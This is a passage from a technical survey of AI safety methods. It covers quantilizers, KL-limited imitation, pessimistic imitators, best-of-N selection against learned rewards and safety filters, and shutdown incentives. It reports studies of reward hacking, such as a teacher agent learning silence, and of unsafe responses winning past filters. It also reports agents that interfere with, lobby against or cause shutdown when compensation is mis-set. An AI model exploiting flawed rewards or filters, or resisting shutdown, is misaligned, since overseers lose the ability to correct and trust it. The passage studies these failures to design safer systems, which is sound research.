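Ordinary imitation training gives the weaker kind of control. It minimises the average log loss on recorded actions, and the reducible part of that loss is $\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,\hat B)$. When this divergence is 0.001 nats, the copy can still give probability 0.001 to an action the staff never take, as in the fourth row of the table. To use the second row, the designer would need to know that the copy is accurate to within a factor of two even for one-in-a-million actions.

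The worst case arises only if the copy's mistakes are high-scoring actions. The quantilizer drops clumsy actions that score low. But a wrong reward tends to be wrong about unusual actions, so some of the copy's mistakes are likely to score highly.

Designers can get a better limit by testing the copy directly, because the quantilizer's harm is at most $1/q$ times the copy's harm, regardless of how the people being copied behave. If three million samples from the copy contain no disaster, its disaster rate is below one in a million with about 95% confidence. This requires a test that detects the disaster and test situations that resemble those the agent will meet.

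Carey tried quantilizers in three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. Each quantilizer learned to imitate the demonstrations with the highest visible reward. In one task, a simulated hopping robot received reward for leaning forward, although its true performance depended on how long it stayed up and how far it travelled. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers had better true performance than the reinforcement learning agents. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a driving task and on a pinball game, which was the only task where the guarantee applied.

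Carey names two sources of error that the theorem leaves out. The quantilizer has only samples from the base distribution, and its neural network approximates the distribution it should sample from. A small $q$ makes both errors worse, since the top 1% of Carey's 380 pinball games is only about four.

### Many steps

A quantilizer that treats each step of a run separately can lose the bound, because the maximum probability ratios multiply across steps. Suppose a robot chooses between two lanes 20 times per shift, each time sampling from the top half of the staff's actions. Staff choose each lane half the time, and the robot's score slightly favours different lanes at different moments. The robot then drives the same sequence every shift, while staff would drive it about once in a million shifts. This is dangerous if the whole sequence causes the harm. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games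 among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

Quantilizing whole runs keeps the ratio at $1/q$, but the agent gains much less than it would by quantilizing each choice. Suppose a run consists of 100 independent choices, each with a score distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 under the base. The base averages 50 points per run. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ at each choice averages 99.5, while one that samples from the top 1% of whole runs averages about 58.

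Quantilal control takes a middle course for MDPs, and it assumes that harm adds up over time, with each state contributing its own amount. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

If the agent's share $d_\pi(s)$ is at most $M$ times the trusted policy's in every state, its total discounted harm is at most $M$ times the trusted policy's, however long it runs. The reward and the limits are linear in these shares, so a standard linear program finds the best policy. The lane example violates the assumption because no single lane change there does any harm.

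Learning the trusted policy weakens this guarantee as well. Suppose staff spend 1 in 10,000 of their discounted time beside an open loading dock. With $M = 10$, the robot spends at most 1 in 1,000 there. If the learned copy of the staff has a total variation error of 0.001 at each step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the coupling argument only guarantees that the copy's share of time in any state is within 9 percentage points of the staff's. The robot's limit is ten times the copy's share, which could be about 90%, so the robot could spend most of its time beside the dock without exceeding it.

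In a comment on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a post about agents that learn human values from observation, Vanessa Kosoy proposed limiting how far an agent's policy can diverge from its human advisor's. If the advisor's policy loses long-term value slowly, then any policy with a small enough Rényi divergence from it would also lose value slowly. The limit would therefore cover gradual damage as well as sudden disasters. Kosoy presented this as a direction for future work, without a proof.

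### Why a KL limit around an imitator can fail

Language model developers commonly use a KL penalty instead of a cap on ratios. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a KL limit around a learned imitator can fail to restrain an advanced agent, even if the people the imitator learned from are entirely safe.

The argument begins with the direction of the KL divergence. Imitation training makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted}\,\|\,\text{learned})$ small, and the limit keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{learned})$ small. Safety depends on $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{trusted})$, which can still be infinite because KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, suppose people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it in 1 run out of 1,000. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted}\,\|\,\text{learned})$ is only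 about 0.001 nats. If the agent copies the imitator exactly, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{learned})$ is 0, but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{trusted})$ is infinite. With a limit of 1 nat around the imitator, the agent can press the button in up to about 22% of runs.

Demonstrations alone are not enough to compute $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{expert})$, because they record what people did, not how likely people were to take the agent's actions. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) makes this point and instead limits $\mathrm{KL}(\text{expert}\,\|\,\text{agent})$, which the designer can estimate from demonstrations. But a limit on this reverse KL does little to keep rare events rare.

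To see whether a very accurate imitator would make the gap harmless, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues study an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. It gives every computer program that could have produced the people's actions a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. As evidence arrives, it raises the weight of programs that predicted the actions well. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

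Suppose an event occurs for the first time, such as a message from a new kind of device. For every program in the mixture, there is another program that behaves identically until this event and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The second program needs $\Delta$ extra bits of code to describe the event, the reward, a search for a high-scoring policy and the score to aim for, so its prior weight is about $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original. Because the two programs made identical predictions until the event, earlier data cannot change that ratio. After the event, the imitator therefore gives the switch a probability of at least roughly $2^{-\Delta}$.

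The agent can therefore adopt the high-reward policy with a KL divergence of about $0.69\Delta$ nats, or about 20 nats if the extra code takes 29 bits. This total does not grow however long the agent continues afterwards, so spreading the KL limit over a longer run does not help. Over 10,000 actions, a limit of 0.002 nats per action adds up to the same 20 nats.

An agent that maximises value within the limit must do at least as well as this policy. If the only ways to earn nearly maximal reward are dangerous, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues assume, the limit permits dangerous behaviour. They consider an agent that can take control of the process that sets its reward. Their conclusion does not follow if a harmless plan earns almost as much as any dangerous one.

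More training data helps very little, because it can only make simple unprecedented events rarer, and it does so very slowly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

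The length of the extra code is harder to judge for real systems. A reward defined by a neural network with billions of weights has a very long description, so the theorem's bound would be too loose to be useful. The bound is much tighter for an agent that adds up the rewards it observes, because that objective takes only a few lines of code. No real system runs Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable, and language models may not share its preference for short programs.

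A cap on probability ratios gives a stronger guarantee here than a KL limit. Suppose the imitator gives the switch a probability of $2^{-29}$, about 1 in 540 million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that samples whole runs from this imitator makes the switch at most about once in 5 million runs. Its KL divergence from the imitator is at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. But an agent limited only by a KL divergence of 4.6 nats can make the switch in about a quarter of runs.

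A limit on total variation does worse than a quantilizer or a KL limit, even when the designer has the trusted policy itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that if an agent maximises value subject to a total variation limit, every action that becomes more likely than under the base policy is optimal for the agent's objective. The limit treats probability moved to any action the same, so the agent moves all of it to the highest-scoring one. If staff never press the button, an agent maximising the raw warehouse reward with a total variation limit of 0.01 presses it in 1% of runs. A finite KL limit around the staff's actual policy would rule out pressing it.

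### The silent teacher

In 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also tested part of their argument on a language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model without conversational training, as the imitator. In each conversation, a reinforcement learning agent built on Mixtral's internal activations wrote the teacher's lines, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward was the sentiment of each student reply, which another model scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (word fragments).

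An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and ignored the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student usually said nothing back, and its empty reply scored 0.5 because its sentiment was neutral. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After that, silence fitted the pattern of the conversation, and Mixtral itself gave it a high probability. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. The 10-nat budget was too small for that switch, and agents trained with it stayed silent less consistently.

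GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the agent with the smaller budget.

| Pair of teachers | Judged better | Judged more complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| The 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

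In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agents gave empty replies even more often, although their budget per token was smaller. The 10-nat agents gave them about as often as in shorter conversations. This supports the claim that the total budget matters more than the budget per token.

With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the imitator does in only 1 conversation out of 22,000. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues think that fewer than 1 in 22,000 of Mixtral's training conversations had a teacher who kept saying nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If so, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral learned to predict. They did not check the training data, so their estimate is a guess.

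The experiment shows that an optimizer can steer an imitator into simple behaviour with only a small KL divergence, but it doesn't show whether dangerous high-reward policies also require so little. As Cohen, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, silence is simple for reasons unrelated to optimality. They ran only three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the latter because it had learned too little. Mixtral is also far weaker than current models. A better imitator might make silence less likely, while a better optimizer might find strategies that these agents missed. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that higher-order Rényi penalties limited the exploitation of a flawed reward better than KL did, but these penalties also measure distance from a model rather than from people.

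### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose a different imitator as the base. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* to act in place of a demonstrator in an environment that never resets. Earlier guarantees for imitation assumed that the environment would reset many times.

The imitator keeps a set of candidate models of the demonstrator and updates their weights as it sees the demonstrator act. It considers every model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all models with higher weights. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

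In the warehouse, suppose two models remain in the top set. In one, staff press the button in 1 run out of 1,000, and in the other they never press it. The lowest probability across the two models is 0 for pressing and 0.999 for the direct route. The imitator therefore never presses the button on its own, and it asks the staff in 1 run out of 1,000.

If the true demonstrator $\mu$ is in the top set, the pessimistic imitator $\nu_\alpha$ gives every action a probability no higher than $\mu$ does. For any agent policy $\pi$,

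$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi}{\nu_\alpha}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha).$$

An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the real demonstrator, so the designer no longer needs a triangle inequality. The programs that switch to a high-reward policy after a new event may still be in the top set, but they can't raise the probability of that policy because the imitator uses the lowest estimate instead of the average.

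This depends on the true demonstrator staying in the top set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it stays there at all times with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. If $w$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\alpha = 10^{-8}$. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models in the top set, so the models disagree more and the agent asks for help more often.

They also bound how often the imitator asks. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, then

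$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The probability of asking must therefore shrink over time, but the total number of requests can still be infinite. A probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ satisfies a bound of this kind and produces about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

The bound was loose in a toy example where Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent recommending restaurants to three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million equally weighted models of the agent, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. With these settings, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubed probabilities is about $2\times10^{50}$. Over 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, in roughly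 4% of the cases where a client needed a recommendation, and no client quit.

### What remains of the guarantee for rare events

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also wanted events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator to stay unlikely under the imitator. They note that people accept a one-in-ten chance of a bad event but keep devastating events far rarer, so a rise from one in a billion to 1% is much worse than a rise from 1% to 2%. Their theorem assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it, and that the true demonstrator stays in the top set. If so, the upper bound on the imitator's probability of a bad event falls to zero as the demonstrator's probability of that event falls to zero.

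The limit falls only as a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability, so in practice it can be useless. With 100 steps, 10 actions, a prior weight of 0.1 on the true demonstrator and $\alpha = 0.001$, the formula rules nothing out unless the demonstrator's probability of the event is below about 1 in $10^{127{,}000}$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda are unsure whether the cubic dependence on $\alpha$ that causes this is necessary. They suggest starting with a long period of pure demonstration, which can greatly raise the weight on the true demonstrator unless most candidates behave almost identically during that period.

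A bigger weakness is the assumption that one of the candidates exactly matches the true demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this infeasible in many contexts and leave approximate versions to later work. They think it plausible that if the candidate that best approximates the demonstrator rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them too.

This may depend on what "best" means, because the weights reward average accuracy. Suppose staff never take a certain harmful action, and the imitator has two candidate models with equal prior weight. Model A also never takes the action but is slightly wrong about ordinary choices, which adds 0.001 nats of log loss per decision. Model B is exactly right about ordinary choices but gives the harmful action a probability of 1 in 10,000, which adds only 0.0001 nats. The evidence favours B by 0.0009 nats per decision on average.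 With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, A drops out of the top set after about 36,000 recorded decisions because of its small errors on choices that don't matter for safety. The imitator then gives the harmful action a probability of 1 in 10,000, and an agent within 1 nat of the imitator could take it about 16% of the time.

In comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy describes delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent also asks for help. It acts alone only when it is confident enough that its advisor might take the same action, and it becomes more cautious as its planning horizon grows. Kosoy proved that the agent loses little value over the long run in a finite MDP if the advisor never falls into a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the optimal action in each state. The advisor can otherwise be far from optimal. Kosoy also extended the result to advisors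 with a small probability of causing lasting damage.

An agent that asks for help needs a human available for as long as it runs, and in an unfamiliar situation its top models may disagree so much that it can't act alone at all. Keeping the agent close to human behaviour also limits how far it can surpass people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" from their scheme and say that it offers no way to reach the best possible performance.

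Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator at a useful scale, so Cohen, Bengio and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that an ensemble of separately trained models might approximate the top set, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every plausible account of the demonstrator. Models trained on the same records may all assign the same wrong probability to an action that never appears in them, and taking the lowest estimate would then be no safer than taking the average.

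## Small average error and hard search

Learned rewards and learned safety filters, like learned imitators, are least reliable in cases that are rare in the training data. Training limits only their average error, so theorems that assume a uniform error bound don't cover them. The harder an agent searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find the cases where the score is wrong.

### How search enlarges an average error

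The warehouse reward that was wrong only on the button tile had an average error of 0.001, yet the robot pressed the button every time. A robot that copied the recorded behaviour would have encountered the error in only 1 step in 10,000.

If no choice is more than $M$ times as likely under the agent as in the data, the average error over the agent's choices is at most $M$ times the average error over the data. An agent that copies the data distribution has $M = 1$. One that takes the best of $N$ samples from the data has $M \le N$. For an exact maximizer, $M$ has no useful limit.

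By the same argument, best-of-$N$ selection can multiply the mean squared error by at most $N$. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the true reward lost by best-of-$N$ includes a term of up to about $\sqrt{N}$ times the root-mean-square error, and they construct cases where the loss is that large. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.01, this term can be about 0.1 at $N = 100$ and about 1, the full range, at $N = 10{,}000$.

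Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study the same problem for agents that fully optimize a learned reward. They ask when a low average error guarantees low regret, which is the value an agent loses relative to the best policy. If the data cover every state and action, a small enough average error does guarantee it. Let $D_{\min}$ be the data probability of the rarest state-action pair. An average error of $\varepsilon$ then means that no single error exceeds $\varepsilon/D_{\min}$, and planning with the learned reward loses at most

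$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon}{D_{\min}(1-\gamma)}.$$

This guarantee is continuous, but it weakens quickly as the average error grows. If the rarest pair makes up 1 in 10,000 of the data and $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing a loss under 10 points out of 100 requires an average error of at most five in a million. When a language model's action is a whole response, the bound is useless because most long responses have probabilities far below one in a trillion.

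The guarantee also requires fixing the data distribution before choosing the error. Fluri and colleagues show that, for any fixed error, some data distributions allow high regret. Suppose a harmful policy uses only state-action pairs that together make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. A learned reward could be exact everywhere else and still give these pairs the highest possible reward. Its average error would be below $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of the reward range, but the harmful policy would be optimal under it. Such a harmful policy exists whenever there are enough separate ways to do harm. If a prompt has 1,000 possible harmful responses, at least one has a probability of 0.001 or less in the data, however the designers collect it.

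The theorem shows that such a reward can have a low average error, but training may not produce one. A network that correctly gives one harmful response a low score will probably also give low scores to paraphrases of that response.

Fluri and colleagues find that the problem persists when a penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy, as in RLHF. For example, suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response a probability of one in a million, all responses have the same true reward, and the KL penalty has a temperature of 0.1. The trained policy puts half its probability on the harmful response if the learned reward overrates that response by $0.1 \times \ln(10^6)$, or about 1.4. Because the reference policy gives this response so rarely, the overrating adds only about 0.0000014 to the average error. Clipping the learned reward to a range of width 1 would limit the harmful response's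 probability to about 2%. With the penalty, a larger error is needed to cause harm, but the average error can still be tiny.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared several kinds of penalty in five environments, using the best weight for each. Penalties that limit which states the agent visits consistently beat those that limit its individual actions, and chi-squared penalties often beat KL penalties. A designer who can't measure the true reward would find it harder to choose those weights.

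### When a filter's mistakes win the ranking

Developers often combine a learned safety filter with a learned reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a system that draws $N$ responses to a prompt, discards those the filter rates as unsafe, and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. The paper uses the term safety hacking for cases where the returned response passed the filter but is unsafe.

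In their simplest example, the model has two possible responses. The unsafe one has probability $u$, passes the filter by mistake, and scores slightly higher than the safe one. The system returns it whenever at least one of the $N$ draws produces it. All $N$ draws are safe with probability $(1-u)^N$, so

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe output}) = 1-(1-u)^N.$$

At $u = 0.0001$, this probability is about 1% for $N = 100$ and 95% for $N = 30{,}000$. If the filter passes anything that scores at least 0.5 and the reward overrates the unsafe response by 0.01, the root-mean-square errors can be as small as 0.005 for the filter and 0.0001 for the reward. Shrinking the reward error further doesn't help as long as the unsafe response still ranks first.

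Usually some safe responses score highly as well. Let $S(t)$ be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and let $U(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe draw. If no safe draw scores above $t$ and at least one unsafe draw that passes does, the system returns an unsafe response. Hence, for every $t$,

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe output}) \ge (1-S(t))^N - (1-S(t)-U(t))^N.$$

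If $t$ is the highest score that any safe response can get, $S(t)$ is zero and the bound becomes $1-(1-U(t))^N$. With $U(t) = 0.01$, Wachi and colleagues calculate a probability of about 0.63 at $N = 100$ and 0.99 at $N = 500$. The 0.01 includes only unsafe responses that pass the filter and outscore every safe response, so it is not the filter's error rate.

The probability of an unsafe output approaches 1 as $N$ grows if there are thresholds $t_N$ above which the expected number of safe draws, $N\,S(t_N)$, shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe draws, $N\,U(t_N)$, grows without limit. This condition requires the unsafe responses that pass to have a heavier upper tail of scores than the safe ones, but their overall share can be arbitrarily small.

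### A limit that does not depend on N

Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of the responses that pass the filter. Suppose the final choice comes from a distribution whose chi-squared divergence from the distribution of passing responses is at most $\chi^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument for rare events then gives

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe output}) \le \kappa + \sqrt{\chi^2\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}.$$

The bound limits how far the final distribution can move, so the number of samples the system draws to get there doesn't appear in it. With $\chi^2 = 1$, the limit is 11% at $\kappa = 0.01$ and 1% at $\kappa = 0.0001$.

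Unlike guarantees that need a uniform error bound, this one needs only a bound on the average error, because the final policy has to stay close to the distribution over which the error is averaged. Every unsafe response that passes has a filter error of at least the passing threshold $b$. If the filter's mean squared error is $\varepsilon_g^2$ and a share $q$ of all responses pass, then $\kappa \le \varepsilon_g^2/(b^2 q)$. For a root-mean-square error of 0.1, a threshold of 0.95 and a pass rate of 83%, $\kappa$ is at most 1.3%.

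The same requirement explains why the bound has to include the initial contamination. A policy that exactly copies the passing responses has $\chi^2 = 0$ but gives an unsafe response with probability $\kappa$, because the system has no signal that separates the filter's mistakes from its correct decisions.

Wachi and colleagues apply the bound through constrained pessimistic sampling, which extends an algorithm by Huang and colleagues. The method clips scores to a fixed range and samples each passing response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. A penalty weight $\beta$ sets the cutoff so that no response becomes more than $1 + \text{range}/\beta$ times as likely as it was among the passing responses.

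### What the experiments found

In a toy test by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of draws were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The learned reward had normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe responses and 1 on the unsafe ones that passed. Best-of-$N$ returned an unsafe response in 2.3% of cases at $N = 1$ and in 99.96% at $N = 8{,}192$, while the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When both groups had a standard deviation of 0.2, the unsafe rate fell to zero by $N = 32$, because the safe responses had higher true rewards and the errors were too small to obscure the difference.

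Pessimistic sampling with $\beta = 1$ kept the unsafe rate between 1.5% and 2.4% at every $N$. Its scores ranged from 0 to 4, so no response could become more than five times as likely, which limits the unsafe rate to 12.5%. With $\beta = 0.02$, the rate reached 15% at the largest $N$.

The language model experiment used 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, wrote 256 responses to each. Llama Guard 3 served as the filter, and a separate classifier's safety labels were treated as ground truth. With the Beaver reward model, the unsafe rate rose from 9.1% at $N = 1$ to 13.4% at $N = 256$. With the Skywork reward model, the rate fell to 6.8% on the same responses with the same filter. At $N = 256$, cases where only unsafe responses passed the filter contributed 1.6 percentage points under both reward models. Cases where an unsafe response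 outscored a safe one contributed 11.7 points under Beaver and 5.3 under Skywork.

Pessimistic sampling had a higher unsafe rate than plain best-of-$N$ under Skywork (8.7% against 6.8%) because it relied less on a ranking that favoured safe responses. Its guarantee covers the worst case and does not make it safer for every reward. The classifier's mistakes also affect every measured rate.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of selection on a simulated robot arm. A policy proposed $N$ short motions, a second simulator predicted and scored their results, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers added errors to the predictions, such as random shifts of about 10 centimetres in object positions. On saved decisions, they discarded every motion with a predicted safety violation and chose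 the highest-scoring of the rest. The number of decisions in which the chosen motion still caused a violation rose from 95 at $N = 5$ to 161 at $N = 75$.

The share of episodes with a violation fell slightly as $N$ grew, in results pooled over 60 tasks and three kinds of error.

| Test | Unsafe rate at $N = 1$ | Unsafe rate at largest $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues, Beaver reward | 9.1% | 13.4% ($N = 256$) |
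| Wachi and colleagues, Skywork reward | 9.1% | 6.8% ($N = 256$) |
| Wachi and colleagues, Beaver with a different filter | 12.1% | 14.8% ($N = 256$) |
| Khattar and colleagues, imperfect predictions | 10.3% | 9.1% ($N = 75$) |
| Khattar and colleagues, exact predictions | 10.3% | 4.5% ($N = 75$) |

The robot's prediction errors cancelled about four fifths of the safety gain that a larger search would otherwise have brought. They had a worse effect on some tasks, including one that involved placing a banana, where violations rose from 40% at $N = 5$ to 80% at $N = 50$. That result comes from ten episodes per setting, and Khattar and colleagues selected the task because it showed the effect. Choosing motions at random, with better ones more likely to be picked, cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2% under one kind of error, but no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

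### Do realistic tails and realistic N make this harmless?

The table supports the objection that nobody reaches the limit the theorems describe. At the values of $N$ that are practical for developers, the rates moved by a few percentage points, sometimes in the safe direction, and most of the risk came from what the filter had already let through. In the toy test, the unsafe rate is only about 3% at $N = 16$ but about 30% at $N = 256$.

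Light-tailed rewards, such as those Kwa and colleagues observed, don't rule out this failure. Their reassuring result for light tails, which they also prove for selection of responses above a score threshold, requires the error to be independent of quality. The errors in the toy test were normal, and therefore light-tailed, but they varied more for unsafe responses than for safe ones. This broke the independence condition and caused the failure. A filter might produce this pattern if the unsafe responses that get past it are unusual ones that the reward model also scores inaccurately.

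Search can also do harm when $N$ is small. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write code repeatedly until it passed a set of tests, then checked the passing code against a more thorough set. When wrong programs that passed the first tests were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10. For weak models and large penalties it was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all.

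Better scoring improves best-of-$N$ selection. Huang and colleagues used a small language model on school mathematics problems with $N = 8{,}192$. Compared with a single answer, best-of-$N$ lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the smallest of four reward models and raised it by 13.1% with the largest.

Tests at a moderate $N$ may not predict what happens at a larger one. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that can't hold as generally as they claim. It says that for any bounded true reward, the true reward has at most one turning point as $N$ grows, which would let a designer find the best $N$ once and stop there. Suppose instead that, ranked by score, the bottom half of responses are bad, those from the median to the top 1% are good, those from there to the top 0.01% are bad, and those above that are good. The chance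 of a good response is then 49% at $N = 1$, 90% at $N = 10$, 10% at $N = 1{,}000$ and nearly 100% at $N = 100{,}000$. The theorem needs a further condition, such as that true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

Training can also search much harder than best-of-$N$ sampling. Best-of-$N$ has a KL divergence from the original model of about $\ln N - 1$, which is 4.5 nats at $N = 256$. The smaller budget that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues gave their conversational agents, 10 nats, corresponds to an $N$ of about 60,000. A reassuring result at $N = 256$ is therefore weak evidence about an agent trained against the same filter and reward.

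Scale of use also matters, because a deployment with a million queries has to account for a one-in-a-million query, which an ordinary evaluation may not contain, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes. The paper estimates such risks by fitting the upper tail of the evaluation results and extrapolating from it. Wachi and colleagues suggest a similar check for best-of-$N$, estimating how fast the expected numbers of safe and unsafe high-scoring responses grow with $N$. The estimate for the unsafe group needs examples of unsafe responses that passed the filter, and these are scarcest when the filter is good.

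## Shutdown acceptance that rests on exact conditions

When a learned reward or a safety filter turns out to be wrong, people can still switch the agent off if it lets them. An agent that gets more reward by running than by stopping has an incentive to interfere with the switch. One remedy gives the agent enough reward for shutting down that it loses nothing by accepting. Another leaves the agent unsure what people want, so an order to stop gives it useful information. Both work in an exact model. But the shutdown reward has to be exactly right unless interfering with the switch reduces the agent's reward, and the uncertainty helps only while the agent expects people to judge better than it does.

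### Paying for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI with uncertain motives and a person ready to destroy it with explosives at the first sign of defection. The explosives add little safety, because the AI can first take control of them or of the person. Armstrong instead considers making the AI indifferent to the threat, an idea called utility indifference. The credited warehouse applies this idea by giving the robot full reward for an interrupted run.

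*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses an agent that acts once, sees whether people have pressed its shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent is rewarded according to the programmers' ordinary objective if nobody presses the button, and receives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does.

Suppose that continuing is worth $v$ points, that the payment falls short of $v$ by $d$, and that people press the button with probability $p$. Leaving the button alone is then worth $v - pd$. Suppose the agent can also interfere, which costs $c$ points and lowers the probability of a press by $\delta$. Interfering is worth $v - c - (p-\delta)d$, so it pays whenever

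$$\delta d > c.$$

If interfering prevents a press that was otherwise certain, $\delta$ is 1, and the agent interferes when the error exceeds $c$. If the payment is too large, the agent gains by causing a press whenever the excess, multiplied by the increase in the probability of a press, exceeds $c$. When $c$ is 0, the agent avoids shutdown if the payment is even slightly too small and seeks it if the payment is even slightly too large.

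Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will prevent the button press if its compensation for being shut down is too low, and cause the press if the compensation is too high. In their version, the agent loses utility for interfering only if nobody presses the button, so it loses somewhat less by interfering. They warn that an agent whose compensation is too high, and who cannot reach its own button, might deliberately do harm to make people press it.

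In the credited warehouse, the detour to the button loses the robot 4 points and removes a 50% chance of interruption, so the robot takes it only if the credit is more than 8 points too low. If the robot can press the button in passing, $c$ is zero and any shortfall is enough to make it press. Real credits would rarely be exact, because they depend on an estimate of the agent's expected earnings. On a task worth 1,000 points, a 1% error in that estimate gives $d = 10$.

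A penalty for interfering would raise $c$, but Soares and colleagues regard penalties as generally unsatisfactory. A penalized agent still gains from avoiding correction, so it has a reason to search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They consider any code that runs such a search dangerous, even if the programmers expect it to find nothing. They want an agent with no incentive to interfere, but a compensating term that exactly cancels the incentive leaves no margin for error.

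### The car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated such an agent in charge of a car factory. The agent earns 2 points per petrol car and 1 per electric car, and builds ten cars per step. After six steps people press a button, and from then on the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car. It can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

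With these rewards, the agent lobbied to delay the press. The lobbying stopped when Holtman raised the reward for an electric car after the press to 2.0. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. The designer would have to balance the rewards before starting the agent, because the agent could lobby over any reward that people chose later.

The balance tolerates small errors, but these results don't show it because Holtman varied the reward in steps of 0.5. An agent that lobbies for one step loses a petrol car, worth 2 points, and shifts the button press by at most one step, or ten cars. If the error is below 0.2 points per car, the agent would gain less than the 2 points it loses by lobbying.

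Holtman then had the agent calculate the payment itself at the moment of the press. It stopped lobbying at every lobbying strength tested. But when Holtman also let it press or disable the button directly, its choice depended on a side effect of doing so:

| Cars built while pressing or disabling the button, compared with normal | The agent's choice |
|---|---|
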